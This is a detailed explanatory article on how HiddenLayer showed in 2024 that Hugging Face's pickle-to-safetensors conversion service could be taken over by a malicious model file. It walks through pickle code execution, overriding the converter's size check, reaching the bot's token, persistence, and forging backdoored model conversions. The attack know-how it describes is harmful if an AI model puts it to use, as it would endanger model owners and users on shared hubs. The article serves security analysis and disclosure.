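# Hijacking automated model conversion bots on model hubs

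## Model files that can run code, and how a hub accepts changes

The company Hugging Face runs a model hub, a website where people publish and download trained machine-learning models and datasets. One of its services converts models from pickle, a file format that can run code on the machine that opens it, to safetensors, a format that holds only numbers. The service had to open the unsafe pickle files to convert them, and it did so while holding the access token of an official bot that many model owners trusted. An access token is a secret string that lets a program act as an account. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed, in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, that an attacker could take over the service with a single malicious model file.

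Hugging Face says its hub now holds over two million models. Most downloads come from strangers, so users' security depends heavily on what a model file can do when they open it.

### Why a pickle is a program

A trained model consists mostly of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The program keeps them in tensors, which are grids with any number of dimensions. To share a model, its maker has to convert the tensors in memory into a stream of bytes that another machine can turn back into the same tensors. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that without this step, everyone who wanted the model would have to train or rebuild it. Running the model also requires its architecture, the code that determines how the numbers combine, and file formats differ in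 how much of the model they store.

Most people build models in Python, which comes with a module called pickle that can save nearly any Python object. PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses pickle by default to save them. The typical PyTorch model on the hub is a file named pytorch_model.bin, which contains data saved with pickle.

A pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python reads and carries out in order, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of Python that does this as a small virtual machine. The machine uses a stack, a pile of items that it works on from the top. Each instruction adds something to the stack or acts on what is already there, and the item on top at the end is the loaded object.

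Most pickle instructions do harmless things, such as putting a number or text on the stack or gathering items into a list. The dangerous ones are GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL, which import a function by name and put it on the stack, and REDUCE, which takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

The format allows function calls because some objects need more than a list of values to rebuild. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor saved as a function and a filename. On loading, Python calls the function, which reads the weights from that file. But the function is specified in the saved data, and the format does not restrict it to functions that rebuild objects. By default, Python imports any function or class named in the data.

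Python's *pickle*, the official documentation page for the module, gives a harmless demonstration using a very short handwritten pickle file. The file's first instruction fetches the function that passes a command to the operating system. The next supplies the text of a command that displays "hello world", and the last calls the function with that text. Anyone who loads the file sees the greeting, without having asked to run anything. The same steps work with any other command.

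Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so an attacker can only call functions that already exist on the victim's machine. This offers little protection, because Python includes functions that run text as Python code. Hugging Face's page uses one of them in a second demonstration, which takes a pickle containing an ordinary sentence and adds instructions to print a line of the attacker's choosing. When Python loads the pickle, it prints the line and then returns the original sentence intact. A model file altered in the same way can still load as a working model, giving its user no reason to suspect anything.

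Loading the file "works like an interpreter", a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs told CyberScoop. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file is valid, so code at the front of a broken file runs before the loader reaches the break. Any test that a program runs on the loaded model also comes too late to stop code in the file.

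Python's documentation advises unpickling only trusted data, but users of model hubs often download files from strangers. On Hugging Face, each model or dataset is kept in a versioned folder called a repository. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickled model. People downloaded the ones with only pickled models more than 400 million times a month. Hugging Face scans each uploaded pickle by listing the functions it would import, without running it, and flags suspicious ones, though the company warns that the scan is not foolproof. PyTorch also offers restricted loading, which allows only a short list of harmless operations.

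### What safetensors stores

Hugging Face released the safetensors file format in September 2022. According to *Crate safetensors*, the software's reference page on Docs.rs, a file begins with eight bytes that hold the header's length as a whole number. The header follows, written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. For each tensor, it lists a name, the type of number, the shape of the grid, and two offsets that mark where the tensor's data begins and ends. The rest of the file is a block of raw numbers, and the offsets count from the start of that block rather than the start of the file.

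Suppose the header lists a tensor of type F16, which means two bytes per number, with the shape 1 by 16 by 256. The tensor holds 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes. If it comes first, its offsets are 0 and 8192, and the next tensor starts at 8192. The loading program finds those bytes, treats them as a grid of the stated shape and attaches the tensor's name. It never looks up a function to call, because the layout has no place to name one.

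The drawback is that the file cannot store the architecture or the other Python objects that people often put in a pickle. Casey and colleagues suspect that this discourages some developers. The architecture usually comes instead from a small configuration file in the repository that names it and a library that already contains the code.

Safetensors protects only against code that an attacker hides in the file to run on loading. It does not verify that the weights are the right ones. An attacker who swaps the weights for worse ones, or who trains a hidden trigger into the model (a backdoor), can save the result as a valid safetensors file. HiddenLayer suggests that a backdoored model might let someone past a facial recognition system or generate disinformation.

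Altered weights are also hard to spot, because a reviewer can't read them like changed lines of code and needs a program to compare them. For a converted model, the comparison is at least well defined, since the new file should contain the same numbers as the old one. But the owner has to load the old file to compare them, and that file is a pickle, which can run code when loaded.

### How a repository changes

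Repositories on the hub use Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of files. People with write access can change a repository directly, and the change takes effect at once. In a personal repository, the owner has write access. Companies and research groups have organisation accounts, whose administrators give members roles. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how those roles determine who can only read and who can write.

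Anyone else with an account can open a pull request on a public repository, unless the owner has switched pull requests off. A pull request is a proposed change that the owner may merge, close or ignore. When the feature launched, Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* gave the example of a user who wants to contribute a model's weights in another library's format, so the company intended from the start for owners to be able to accept weights from outsiders.

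Outside contributors on GitHub, a code-sharing site, usually work in their own copy of a repository. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that contributors to its hub instead push their files straight into the target repository, under a separate label such as refs/pr/42. A normal download leaves out these files, but anyone can fetch them from the owner's repository by giving the label, even before the owner has looked at them.

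In *What is safetensors ?*, a help page for its image-generation library, Hugging Face told users who wanted a safe copy of a model to request a conversion and then load the new file by its label, without waiting for the owner. The conversion service's published source code shows that its pull requests include a notice to owners that the demonstration widgets on the model's page will use the new file even if the owner never merges it.

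A code change titled *Make using safetensors files automated* added automatic conversion to transformers, the company's main library for loading models. When a user requires safetensors and the repository has no such file, the library looks for an open pull request that contains one and loads the model from there. If it finds none, it requests one from the conversion service and waits. Before it relies on an existing pull request in a public repository, it checks that the author is SFconvertbot, the conversion service's official account.

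The bot's pull request only adds a file, model.safetensors, and leaves pytorch_model.bin in place. But the transformers library loads safetensors weights whenever they are available, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. After the merge, people running the same code as before therefore load the weights from the new file. If those weights differ from the old ones, keeping the original file in the repository does not protect these users.

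### Tokens, service accounts and Spaces

A program that changes a repository on the hub proves which account it acts for with an access token, which works in place of a password. The hub cannot distinguish a thief with a valid token from the rightful user. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token allows downloads of anything the account can see, including private repositories. A write token also allows changes to anything the account can change. A fine-grained token works only on the repositories its creator lists, and the company recommends this type for programs in regular use because a leak does less damage.

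SFconvertbot is a service account, meaning that a program uses it rather than a person. It predates the formal product called "service accounts" that Hugging Face introduced for its enterprise customers in 2026. Those accounts belong to no individual and work only with fine-grained tokens (Hugging Face, 2026).

The conversion service runs in a Space, a container on Hugging Face's servers where a user or the company runs a small web application. A Space's code sits in a Git repository, often a public one, so a token does not belong in it. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* tells developers to enter tokens as secrets in the settings page, and most kinds of Space then pass them to the application as environment variables, named values that the program can look up. This hides a token from people who read the source code, but code running inside the application can still read it. A Space can also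 make outgoing connections over the ordinary web ports, which the converter needs to download models and send back the results.

To request a conversion, a user types a repository's name into the service's web page. The application downloads the pickle, loads it, writes the tensors to a safetensors file and opens a pull request as SFconvertbot. Casey and colleagues stress that anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so the user needs no rights over the repository. Hugging Face's help page presented this as a way to keep users safe, because if the pickle contained anything bad, "it's Huggingface hub that will get issues, not your own computer". This did protect the user's computer, but it also let strangers choose which pickles the service opened, in a container that held the bot's token.

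### Writing, proposing and being believed

How much an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on the account it belongs to. Write permission gives the most direct control over a repository. An attacker with a write token from a member of Google's organisation who has the write role could replace a model without anyone's approval. Almost any account can propose a change, but that permission alone is of little use to an attacker, since a sensible owner will be wary of new weights from an unknown account.

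SFconvertbot submitted changes by pull request, like any outsider, and its token could not overwrite an organisation's files unless that organisation had made it a member. But owners trusted it because they recognised its name and knew that the company backed it, not because of any hub setting. In the transformers library, its special status came from a line of code that compares the author's name with a fixed string.

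HiddenLayer looked at the repository of a popular Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in a month. The only pull request Google had ever merged there was from SFconvertbot, and it had rejected another that proposed a change to the model's description. HiddenLayer picked this one repository to make its point, and its broader claim that owners widely accept the bot's changes without dispute is too strong. Casey and colleagues examined about 43,000 of the conversion tool's pull requests and found that most owners ignore them. An ignored pull request can still be a risk, because it stays open, and the transformers library looks for an open pull request from SFconvertbot when a user asks for the safe format.

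## 2022 to 2023: the converter is built, audited and given its own account

Hugging Face first released safetensors on 23 September 2022. Six days later, the repositories of two language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, already had safetensors files. Casey and colleagues traced the files in both to one person, who belonged to the two organisations that own the models and had also worked on the safetensors software, an advantage that other model owners lacked.

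Hugging Face and two partners later explained why they wanted a new format, in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Many people in machine learning did not know how dangerous pickles were, though security specialists did. The new format also loaded faster, and programs could read part of a file without loading the rest. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* called the danger from pickles acceptable while the field was young, but unacceptable once open sharing became central to it.

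Safetensors was a safe format, but it could only help once models were stored in it, and in 2022 the hub was full of pickle files. Owners could convert their own models, but many had never heard of safetensors. Users who distrusted a stranger's pickle file would have to open it to convert it. A hosted converter solved both problems by opening the file on someone else's machine.

The first recorded conversion was on 7 November 2022, about six weeks after the safetensors format was released. Casey and colleagues studied how older models moved to safetensors by examining 1,032 repositories that predated the format and were updated by their owners in 2024. They found 418 commits (saved sets of changes) that added safetensors files. Of these, 95.7% merged a pull request from the conversion tool, so owners in this group rarely did the conversion themselves.

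### How a conversion works

The service consists of two short Python programs, whose source code Hugging Face publishes. The program app.py displays the web form, and convert.py does the conversion. People can also run convert.py on their own computers. The steps below follow the current code, which differs from the 2023 version in some details and, more importantly, in how it opens the pickle.

A user enters the name of a repository, and the script gets a list of its files from the hub. It stops if the repository already has a safetensors file, or if SFconvertbot has already proposed one for the same version of the repository. Otherwise it downloads pytorch_model.bin into a temporary folder. If the owner has split the model across several files, as is common with large models, the script reads an index and downloads each file.

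The script then opens the file with torch.load, PyTorch's standard function for loading saved models, and discards any data other than the weights. Some tensors appear under two names but share the same numbers in memory. Safetensors handles these differently from PyTorch, so the script keeps one copy and records the other name in the new file's header. It then writes the result as model.safetensors.

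The script then raises an error if the new file is more than 1% larger than the old one, which might happen if it wrote shared numbers twice. Next, it loads the new file and compares every tensor with the one it got from the pickle. If they all match, the Hugging Face script opens a pull request titled "Adding `safetensors` variant of this model", deletes the temporary folder and gives the user a link.

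The service probably once did a third check. A 2023 version of Hugging Face's script imported tools for building a complete model, and the current version still contains an unused function that compares the warnings from loading a model in each format. Casey and colleagues also read a discussion in which Hugging Face developers said that the tool double-checked the code for running a model but did not compare hidden states, the intermediate numbers a model computes before its answer.

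These checks are sensible protection against a faulty conversion, but they come too late to stop a malicious pickle, whose code runs in the same Python process.

Every request also goes through the same application, which converts one model at a time and queues up to ten requests. The same running program could therefore process a stranger's test file and a large company's model within minutes of each other. Users could submit a public repository for conversion without its owner's permission. Even when the form required users to identify themselves, a read token was enough, according to its instructions, because the service would only propose a change.

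### From the user's account to the bot's

At first, the service opened pull requests in the name of whoever requested them. Users pasted an access token into the form, and the application used it to download the model and submit the new file. The Space also had its own token, but in an early version of Hugging Face's form, the application used it only to log conversions of public models in a public dataset. Casey and colleagues retrieved 8,333 pull requests from that log, which covers the period before April 2023.

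Owners therefore received converted weights from many kinds of accounts. Narsil, a Hugging Face employee who wrote most of the converter's code, offered a converted copy of a larger GPT-2 model on 19 February 2023. The pull request, *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model* (Narsil, 2023), had no description, and another user merged it three days later. Balabalabalaclava, an ordinary user, opened a pull request with the same title. Someone closed it, and a second person reopened it, tested the file with a separate checking tool and asked whether there was still interest in merging it.

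Casey and colleagues date the change to March 2023, when the tool began to open pull requests from SFconvertbot. This is consistent with a repository history on Hugging Face (2023), which includes a commit from the bot dated 2 April. But the switch was probably not complete until later that year. Hugging Face's version of the form from about the middle of 2023 still required a token from the user and opened the pull request with it. The next change to the form listed in Hugging Face's *Commit History* for the Space is an update of Gradio, the toolkit that displays the form. File dates on Hugging Face place that update at around November 2023. In the meantime, staff may have run the script with the bot's token while the public form still used its users' tokens.

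After the switch, the application used the bot's token for every public model and asked for a user's token only if the model was private. The form still instructed everyone to paste one in. When HiddenLayer's researchers tried the service in early 2024, they skipped that step and the conversion succeeded.

The new arrangement had advantages over the old one, in which users gave a personal token to a program that was about to open a pickle, often a stranger's. Code in the pickle would have run in the same process as the token. Owners could also now recognise the bot's pull requests as official. One owner merged SFconvertbot's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model* after confirming that it was "a legit upgrade from HF folks". The owner of the repository with the April commit later deleted its safetensors file, hoping that the bot would make a new one for the latest version of the model.

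The drawback was that all the public conversions now used a single token. Under the old arrangement, an attacker who uploaded a malicious pickle and asked the service to convert it sent their own token with the request, so stealing that token gained nothing. The attacker could have gone after the Space's logging token or tried to catch other users' tokens, but that would have taken more work or some luck. Under the new arrangement, the first malicious file to run could reach the official bot's token, which an attacker could use to propose changes under the name that owners had learned to trust.

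The pull requests also appeared under the bot's name, and their text links to the conversion service without identifying the user who requested the conversion. An owner could not tell whether the request came from a fan of the model, a Hugging Face employee or someone testing an attack.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy in New York, reviewed safetensors in March 2023, the same month that the bot's account appeared. Hugging Face commissioned the review together with EleutherAI, an AI research group, and Stability AI, a company known for its image generators. Two consultants worked from 20 to 24 March with access to the source code and documentation. Their findings appeared in May in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023).

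The auditors were assigned to review the library that reads and writes safetensors files. They looked for ways to run code or crash a program through it, and for gaps in the format's definition. They rated three of their ten findings as medium severity, three as low and three as informational, and left the severity of one undetermined.

Most of the findings concerned malformed files. For example, the library did not check that the tensors filled the whole data section, so an attacker could append other material to a valid safetensors file and create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program might read it as a harmless safetensors model, while another read it as a different model with a backdoor. To illustrate the problem, the auditors made their report a polyglot that opens as a PDF but also works as a ZIP archive containing four example files. A polyglot can cause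 a program to load a different model from the one intended, but reading it as safetensors still runs no code.

Finding 8 concerned the converter. The repository under review contained a copy of convert.py, which called torch.load without turning on restricted loading, so a malicious pickle could run any code during conversion. The auditors rated the attack difficulty as low, which on their scale means that the flaw is well known and that attackers can find or script the tools to exploit it. In their example, someone uploads a malicious PyTorch model to the hub, where its code runs when the script converts it.

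HiddenLayer demonstrated essentially this attack eleven months later. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether the hub ran the script or, if it did, what protected the system. They could have answered the first question from public information, since the service had been converting models since November and its pull requests linked to the page where it ran. The protections were harder to judge from source code alone. On the auditors' scale, a flaw is high severity if it could affect numerous users and have serious consequences. This one would arguably have qualified in a hosted converter with an official bot's token, but nothing in the finding suggests that the auditors knew about the bot.

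Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that, in the short term, Hugging Face warn users not to run convert.py on files they did not trust. The existing documentation explained that nobody could put code into the new safetensors file, but did not mention the danger to the computer doing the conversion. In the long term, they recommended that the company switch on restricted loading if possible, or else remove the script.

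The auditors reviewed Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The exception was an informational finding about empty tensors. Hugging Face had started to reject these, but went back to accepting them after learning that PyTorch and other libraries produced them. For finding 8, the company had added a warning and a confirmation message to the script. The auditors marked the finding "resolved", although these changes followed only their short-term advice. The fix review mentions no change to the way the script opened pickles.

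In their joint announcement, the three organisations wrote that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This was a fair description of the safetensors library, but the announcement's list of important findings omits finding 8, which has "arbitrary code execution" in its title. The organisations published and linked the full report, which includes the finding, but anyone who read only the announcement would have had no reason to worry about the converter.

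### Why the warning did not protect the service

The warning makes sense for someone who runs convert.py on their own computer, because they may know where the file came from and the risk is to their own machine. In the current version, the script warns that it is about to open a pickle, which is "inherently unsafe", and asks whether to continue. Even for this user, the warning gives little protection, because pressing Enter counts as a yes and a command-line option skips the question.

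The prompt never appears on the hosted service. It is in a part of convert.py that runs only when someone starts the file directly. The web application instead imports the conversion function and calls it with the repository's name, so the program goes straight to downloading and opening the pickle.

Moving the question to the web form would not have helped much either. The pickle opens on Hugging Face's servers, so the person filling in the form takes no risk, and an attacker would click yes. The risk falls on the company and the owners of the repositories the bot can write to, who are not there to answer. A hosted service has to protect them in its code, by refusing to carry out dangerous instructions or by keeping the token away from the process that opens the file.

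The current prompt adds to the service's risk by inviting people who don't trust a file to use the hosted converter or another online service instead. This sends the files people most suspect to where the bot's token is. The wording may have changed since April 2023, but it matches the advice on Hugging Face's help page.

### What Hugging Face wrote about containment

That help page also contains the closest thing to a public statement on how the company planned to contain a malicious file. After explaining that any problems would affect the hub, it adds, "And we're equipped with dealing with it," but gives no details. There was some basis for this confidence. Spaces are designed to run code from strangers, and each one runs in a container that separates it from the rest of the company's systems. HiddenLayer also judged that most of the risk was to the hub's repositories and their users,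 not to Hugging Face itself. But the container did not protect the bot's token, which was inside it.

In mid-2024, the open threads on the converter's public Hugging Face discussion board included complaints about failed conversions, missing weights and a model whose output changed after conversion. One user asked whether they could pay someone to convert a model. No thread title mentioned security or sandboxing (confining a program to limit the damage it can do), which suggests that users had other concerns. Staff may have discussed the subject in private or in threads they had since closed.

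After the audit, the three organisations planned to make safetensors their default format, and Hugging Face said its transformers library would install the safetensors software automatically. Around the end of 2023, a change let transformers request conversions, so people could use the converter without seeing its web page. In February 2024, ten months after the auditors had marked finding 8 as resolved, HiddenLayer looked at the script and found that torch.load would still run code from a pickle.

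## February 2024: a model file takes over the converter

HiddenLayer published its findings on 21 February 2024. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) describes the company as a two-year-old startup and credits the report to Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz. They had wondered how the conversion service opened PyTorch files, because one ordinary call to torch.load is enough to let a malicious file take over the machine.

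The researchers used their own copy of the converter, the live service, and a Space they built to imitate it. They tested some steps only on the copy or the imitation, and inferred some of the most serious consequences without testing them anywhere.

### A file that prints "hi"

Wickens and Schulz started with the source code. They found that convert.py contained the warning Hugging Face had added after the 2023 audit, but still opened pickles using torch.load without restrictions. They then looked for differences in the hosted version and concluded that it was the same program.

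To make a test file, they took AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that comes with PyTorch's image library, and added an instruction to its pickle to print the word "hi". They first tested the file on their own copy of the converter. The word appeared in the output, so the converter had run code from the model file.

An altered pickle can still load as a working model, but in this test the script's size check stopped the conversion with an error because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. HiddenLayer attributed the difference to the code it had added, but that explanation doesn't fit well. AlexNet has about 61 million weights, which normally take four bytes each, so 1% of the file is more than two megabytes, while the added instruction was a few dozen bytes long. In both an older copy of the script on Hugging Face and the current version, the check also raises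 an error only if the safetensors file is larger than the pickle, whereas extra code makes the pickle larger. Perhaps the researchers' tool compressed the model when it repacked the file, which would have made the pickle smaller than the safetensors copy.

Whatever the cause, the error came after the word "hi", so an attacker who only wanted to run code on the server could have ignored the failed conversion. The researchers had to pass the check because they also wanted the service to finish the conversion and open a pull request.

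### How the file switched off the check

One option was to use a much larger model, so that any added code would be a tiny fraction of the file. The researchers wanted a method that worked with any PyTorch model, so they targeted the check itself. They first considered making the file sizes match, but their code ran while the converter was loading the pickle, before there was a safetensors file to resize.

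They could still change what the converter would do next. Each time a Python program calls a function, it looks the function up by name, and any code in the same process can assign that name to a different function. The code in the pickle ran inside the converter's process, so it could replace the size check before the script called it.

The size check takes two file names and raises an error if the sizes are unacceptable. Otherwise it returns nothing, so any function that accepts two pieces of text without failing can replace it. Wickens and Schulz chose a standard Python function that joins two parts of a file path. When the converter reached the check, it joined the two names, discarded the result and continued.

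Their first attempt at the swap failed because the text they inserted could not contain an equals sign, which Python normally uses to assign a value. This was probably because the Python function they used to run the text accepts only expressions and rejects assignments, though HiddenLayer attributed it to PyTorch. They got around the restriction by assigning the value through a function call, and their copy of the converter then accepted the malicious model.

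A check can only constrain hostile code if it runs somewhere the code cannot reach. A stricter size check would not have helped, because the attacker could have replaced it in the same way. Hostile code could also replace the comparison of old and new tensors, or change the weights before the script saves them so that the two sets match.

### The live service

The researchers then uploaded the malicious model to their own repository on the hub and submitted it to the real converter. SFconvertbot opened a pull request in the repository. This first result from Hugging Face's own servers was indirect evidence that the code had run there, because the researchers' own copy of the converter had rejected the model until the code replaced the size check.

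Wickens and Schulz got direct evidence while working on a different problem, finding the bot's token. The service opened its pull requests from the container where it loaded the pickles, so they reasoned that the token was probably there too. The source code showed that Hugging Face's web form reads the token from an environment variable at startup and passes it to the converter with each request for a public model. Code in the pickle could read the same variable.

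Deleting the variable after startup would not have protected the token. The application needs the token whenever someone submits a public model, so it has to keep a copy in memory, where hostile code in the process could look for it.

To steal the token, an attacker would also need a way to get it out of the container. The researchers knew the converter could reach Hugging Face, because it downloaded models and sent back results, but they didn't know whether it could reach anywhere else. They altered the malicious model to send a web request to an address they controlled when it was loaded, and a request arrived from the machine running the conversion service. This confirmed that their code ran on the live service and could send data to an outside site.

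Blocking connections to outside sites would have prevented only one way of misusing the token. Hostile code could still have used the token to send requests to the hub from inside the converter. It might also have hidden the token in the converted file, which the service would have delivered to the attacker's repository.

HiddenLayer says that it did not leak the token and that it stopped once it had confirmed its findings. Its report's conclusion that the researchers "could have stolen the token" is therefore an inference, though a strong one. They had run code inside the live converter, found in the source code where the program kept the token, and received a message from the machine. SFconvertbot also opened a pull request on their own repository, which shows that the running service held a working token, since they had not supplied one. To steal it, they would only have had to include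 it in the message.

### Staying after the job ends

Wickens and Schulz wanted to know whether the service started afresh for each user. A malicious file could steal a token either way, but it could affect the next person's conversion only if the service kept running between jobs, leaving the file's changes in place.

They tested this on their own Space rather than on the live converter, and built it with Gradio, which the converter also uses. Their application ran any code a visitor typed in, as a substitute for opening a malicious pickle. It also had a small function that returned "Hello World!" whatever the input. This function stood in for the part of convert.py that writes the finished safetensors file to disk, which they would want to replace in a real attack.

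The researchers limited themselves to code that would also work from inside a pickle. The code wrote a new function to a file in the container and replaced the greeting function in memory with it. The application then answered "pwned" instead of "Hello World!", even after they refreshed the page and entered harmless input.

HiddenLayer wrote that this proved an attacker could run code whenever anyone tried to convert a model. The test shows only that a simple Gradio application in a Space can keep running between page loads, so that one visitor's changes affect later visits. It does not show how Hugging Face managed the real converter. If the company restarted the converter's Space after each job or at regular intervals, each restart would have restored the original functions, and the attacker would have had to submit the malicious model again. *Malice in Chains* (Janus, Bonner and Wickens),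 the slides for a 2024 conference talk by HiddenLayer staff, more cautiously calls persistence "possible".

It probably would have worked anyway. The published form loads the conversion function once, when the application starts, and calls it for each request. Nothing in the code restarts the process between jobs. The live service had already run a job in which the researchers' file replaced one of convert.py's functions. The researchers had not shown that such a change would outlast the job, but a Python process normally keeps such changes until it ends.

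### Opening pull requests as SFconvertbot

An attacker with the bot's token could have used it from any computer until Hugging Face revoked it. They could have opened pull requests as SFconvertbot on any public repository that accepted them, with any files and explanation they chose. HiddenLayer imagined an owner accepting what looked like a security update from an official account.

The researchers describe causing only one pull request, which the service opened in the normal way on their own repository. They never sent a forged one to anyone else, but it is safe to infer that they could have, because any account can propose a change to a public repository.

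An attacker could easily have forged a conversion, because the title and message of a genuine one are fixed text in Hugging Face's public script and could have been copied exactly. The new file would also have had a plausible reason to be there, and a reviewer would have seen only a large block of numbers on the page.

A forged conversion could have blocked the real one. If SFconvertbot has already proposed a conversion of the current version of a model, the service stops and gives the user a link to that pull request. The script cannot detect that someone else was using the bot's account, so the official converter would have sent a user who asked for a safe copy to the attacker's file. In the current script, this happens even if the model's owner has closed the earlier pull request.

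### Altering the models that other people submit

An attacker who could stay in the converter would not have needed to copy the token out of it. They could have replaced the function that saves the new file with one that changed the weights first. When someone submitted a model, the service would have reported success, and SFconvertbot would have opened a real pull request with the expected title but altered weights.

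An owner would have been less likely to suspect this than an unsolicited, forged pull request, because the conversion request was genuine, perhaps the owner's own, and the result came through the official service. HiddenLayer stresses that the user would see no sign of the change. Comparing the new tensors with those in the original pickle could still reveal it, if done outside the compromised converter.

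HiddenLayer tested only the replacement of the greeting function in its own Space. It did not produce an altered model on the live service or describe producing one on its local copy. It also did not discuss the tensor comparison, which would have caught a replacement that simply saved different numbers. To avoid this, an attacker would also have had to disable the comparison or change the weights in memory. Code that already controlled the process could do either.

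Anyone can request the conversion of a public repository, so attackers who had taken over the converter could have submitted a well-known company's model themselves rather than waiting for someone else to do it. The service would then have opened the pull request for them.

The converter normally skips repositories that already contain a safetensors file. HiddenLayer suggests that an attacker could still reach these repositories when the owner uploads a new version of the PyTorch file and someone converts it again. The published code, however, would block that second conversion unless the owner had deleted the old safetensors file. The attacker would have had to disable this check too, or use a stolen token to propose a replacement directly.

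### Capturing users' own tokens

SFconvertbot could not access private models, so to convert one, the user ticked a box and pasted in an access token. The service used that token to download the model and open the pull request. Hostile code that stayed in the process could have copied each token as it came in.

HiddenLayer did not test this in any of its three settings. It follows from how the application works, but only if the hostile code persisted, or at least ran while another user's request was in memory. A malicious file that ran alone and left nothing behind would have exposed only the service's own token.

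HiddenLayer says that an attacker could compromise the user's repository and view every private repository, dataset and model that the user could access. The extent of the attacker's access would depend on the token's permissions. Even a read token gives access to the user's private repositories, including, according to Hugging Face, those of organisations the user belongs to. An employee who converted one private model could therefore have exposed the company's other private repositories.

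Users who followed the converter's instructions pasted a read token, which would not have let an attacker change files directly. The attacker could probably still have proposed changes in the user's name, as the converter did. Some users may have pasted a write token because they already had one.

The converter also received tokens that it did not need. If a user ticks the box for a private model but enters the name of a public one, the current form uses the bot's token instead, but the application has already received the user's token. When the transformers library automatically requests a conversion, it includes any token that the user supplied for loading the model, even if the model is public. Some people may therefore have sent their tokens to the converter without seeing its web page.

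A stolen user token would have been more useful for spying than the bot's token because it gave access to private repositories, but less useful for tampering with strangers' models, whose owners had no reason to trust that user.

### Whether the bot had write access

HiddenLayer says that an attacker with SFconvertbot's token could send pull requests to any repository on the hub, or request changes to one. This is narrower than write access, which usually means the power to change, without anyone's approval, the files that people download by default. HiddenLayer did not show that the bot had this power over anybody's repository.

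A forged pull request would have placed a file inside a repository such as Google's, because the hub stores proposed changes there. But a stranger with a new account can do the same, so this ability was not unique to the bot.

The hub imposed this limit, not the converter. The converter's script uploads its files to the hub with a setting that makes the change a pull request. Someone with the stolen token could have left that setting out and tried to change the main version of the model. The hub would then have checked SFconvertbot's permissions, and the attempt should have failed unless the owner had given the bot write access.

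The token was therefore valuable mostly because it gave access to the SFconvertbot name, which could also have provided cover for a large campaign. If a new account proposed changes to thousands of models in a week, people would probably take it for spam, but SFconvertbot had been doing this for months. An attacker using the account could have hidden a few bad files among many real ones.

The token probably also gave control over pull requests that the bot had already opened, since the author of a pull request can normally add changes while it is open. If this applied to SFconvertbot, an attacker could have replaced the file in an old, genuine conversion that the owner had never merged or closed. People who loaded the model through the pull request's label would then have received the new file without the owner's approval, so for them the effect would have been close to that of write access.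 HiddenLayer does not mention this possibility.

It is harder to establish whether the bot could write directly to any repository. Its public profile, Hugging Face's *Safetensors convertbot*, lists no organisations, models or datasets, which is consistent with an account that could only propose changes. However, a profile does not show all of an account's permissions, and it might leave out private repositories or memberships.

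The converter's history suggests it may have had wider rights. Before the service switched to the bot's account, it had its own token for logging conversions in a public dataset. Hugging Face's code for a related converter uses that token to copy the dataset, which belongs to an organisation named safetensors. Anyone can download a public dataset without a token, so the program presumably needed one to save new entries. The main converter's current code still contains the logging step, but a condition keeps it from running.

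The old logging token and the later bot token were stored in environment variables with the same name. Hugging Face may have replaced one with the other or used a single account throughout. If SFconvertbot did inherit write access to the log, someone who stole its token could at least have tampered with the record of past conversions.

A broader role for the bot in the safetensors organisation would have been much more serious, because that organisation owns the converter's Space and the repository containing its source code. An attacker who could write to that repository could have changed the converter's code, and a restart would have loaded the attacker's version instead of removing it. No public evidence shows that the bot had such a role. HiddenLayer could not have found out without using the token, but Hugging Face could have checked the account's permissions.

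## 2024: the response, and how far forged changes could have reached

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing its report, to give the company time to shut down or protect the converter. The report does not state how much notice the company had or mention a reply. Security Boulevard's article repeats that the researchers warned Hugging Face but includes no comment from the company. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a statement, so the best evidence of its response is the converter's source code.

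### Changes to the converter

In February 2024 the script still loaded pickle files without restrictions. The version Hugging Face now publishes uses restricted loading, which would reject HiddenLayer's test file before its hidden code could run. The 2023 auditors had recommended this change as their long-term fix.

It is unclear when Hugging Face introduced restricted loading. Hugging Face lists 74 commits for a copy of the Space's files that includes a change proposed around February 2024. The main version had 77 by early 2026, and its file list shows that convert.py was last edited around January 2026. The company therefore changed the Space only three or four times in roughly two years, and at least one of those edits was to the description file. Restricted loading could have arrived within days of HiddenLayer's report or almost two years later. If it came late, the live service stayed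 open until then to a publicly documented attack.

In their sample of older repositories, Casey and colleagues saw a spike of 131 conversions on 27 March 2024, five weeks after the report. They conjecture that Hugging Face had just released a repaired version of the tool, but say they found no concrete evidence for this.

There are other possible explanations. The chart shows when owners merged conversions, and the 131 merges that day are about a third of the roughly 400 in the sample. So many separate owners seem unlikely to have heard of an unannounced repair and acted on it the same day. A single organisation with many models could have merged a backlog of the bot's pull requests in an afternoon. The sample would also exaggerate such an event, because it includes only repositories whose last change was in 2024. A model untouched for years would have entered the sample just because its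 owner merged a pull request that day.

Hugging Face has not changed the web application, app.py, since about November 2023. The application still reads the bot's token and runs the conversion in the same process. In the published code, restricted loading is therefore the token's only protection against a malicious pickle. The company may have added other protection outside the code, such as limits on the container's network connections, but it has not described any.

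The safetensors library has its own copy of convert.py in a separate repository, so fixing the Space does not automatically fix that copy. Checkmarx, which sells security tools for software developers, says the conversion in that copy is a simple wrapper around torch.load and that Hugging Face's developers know this.

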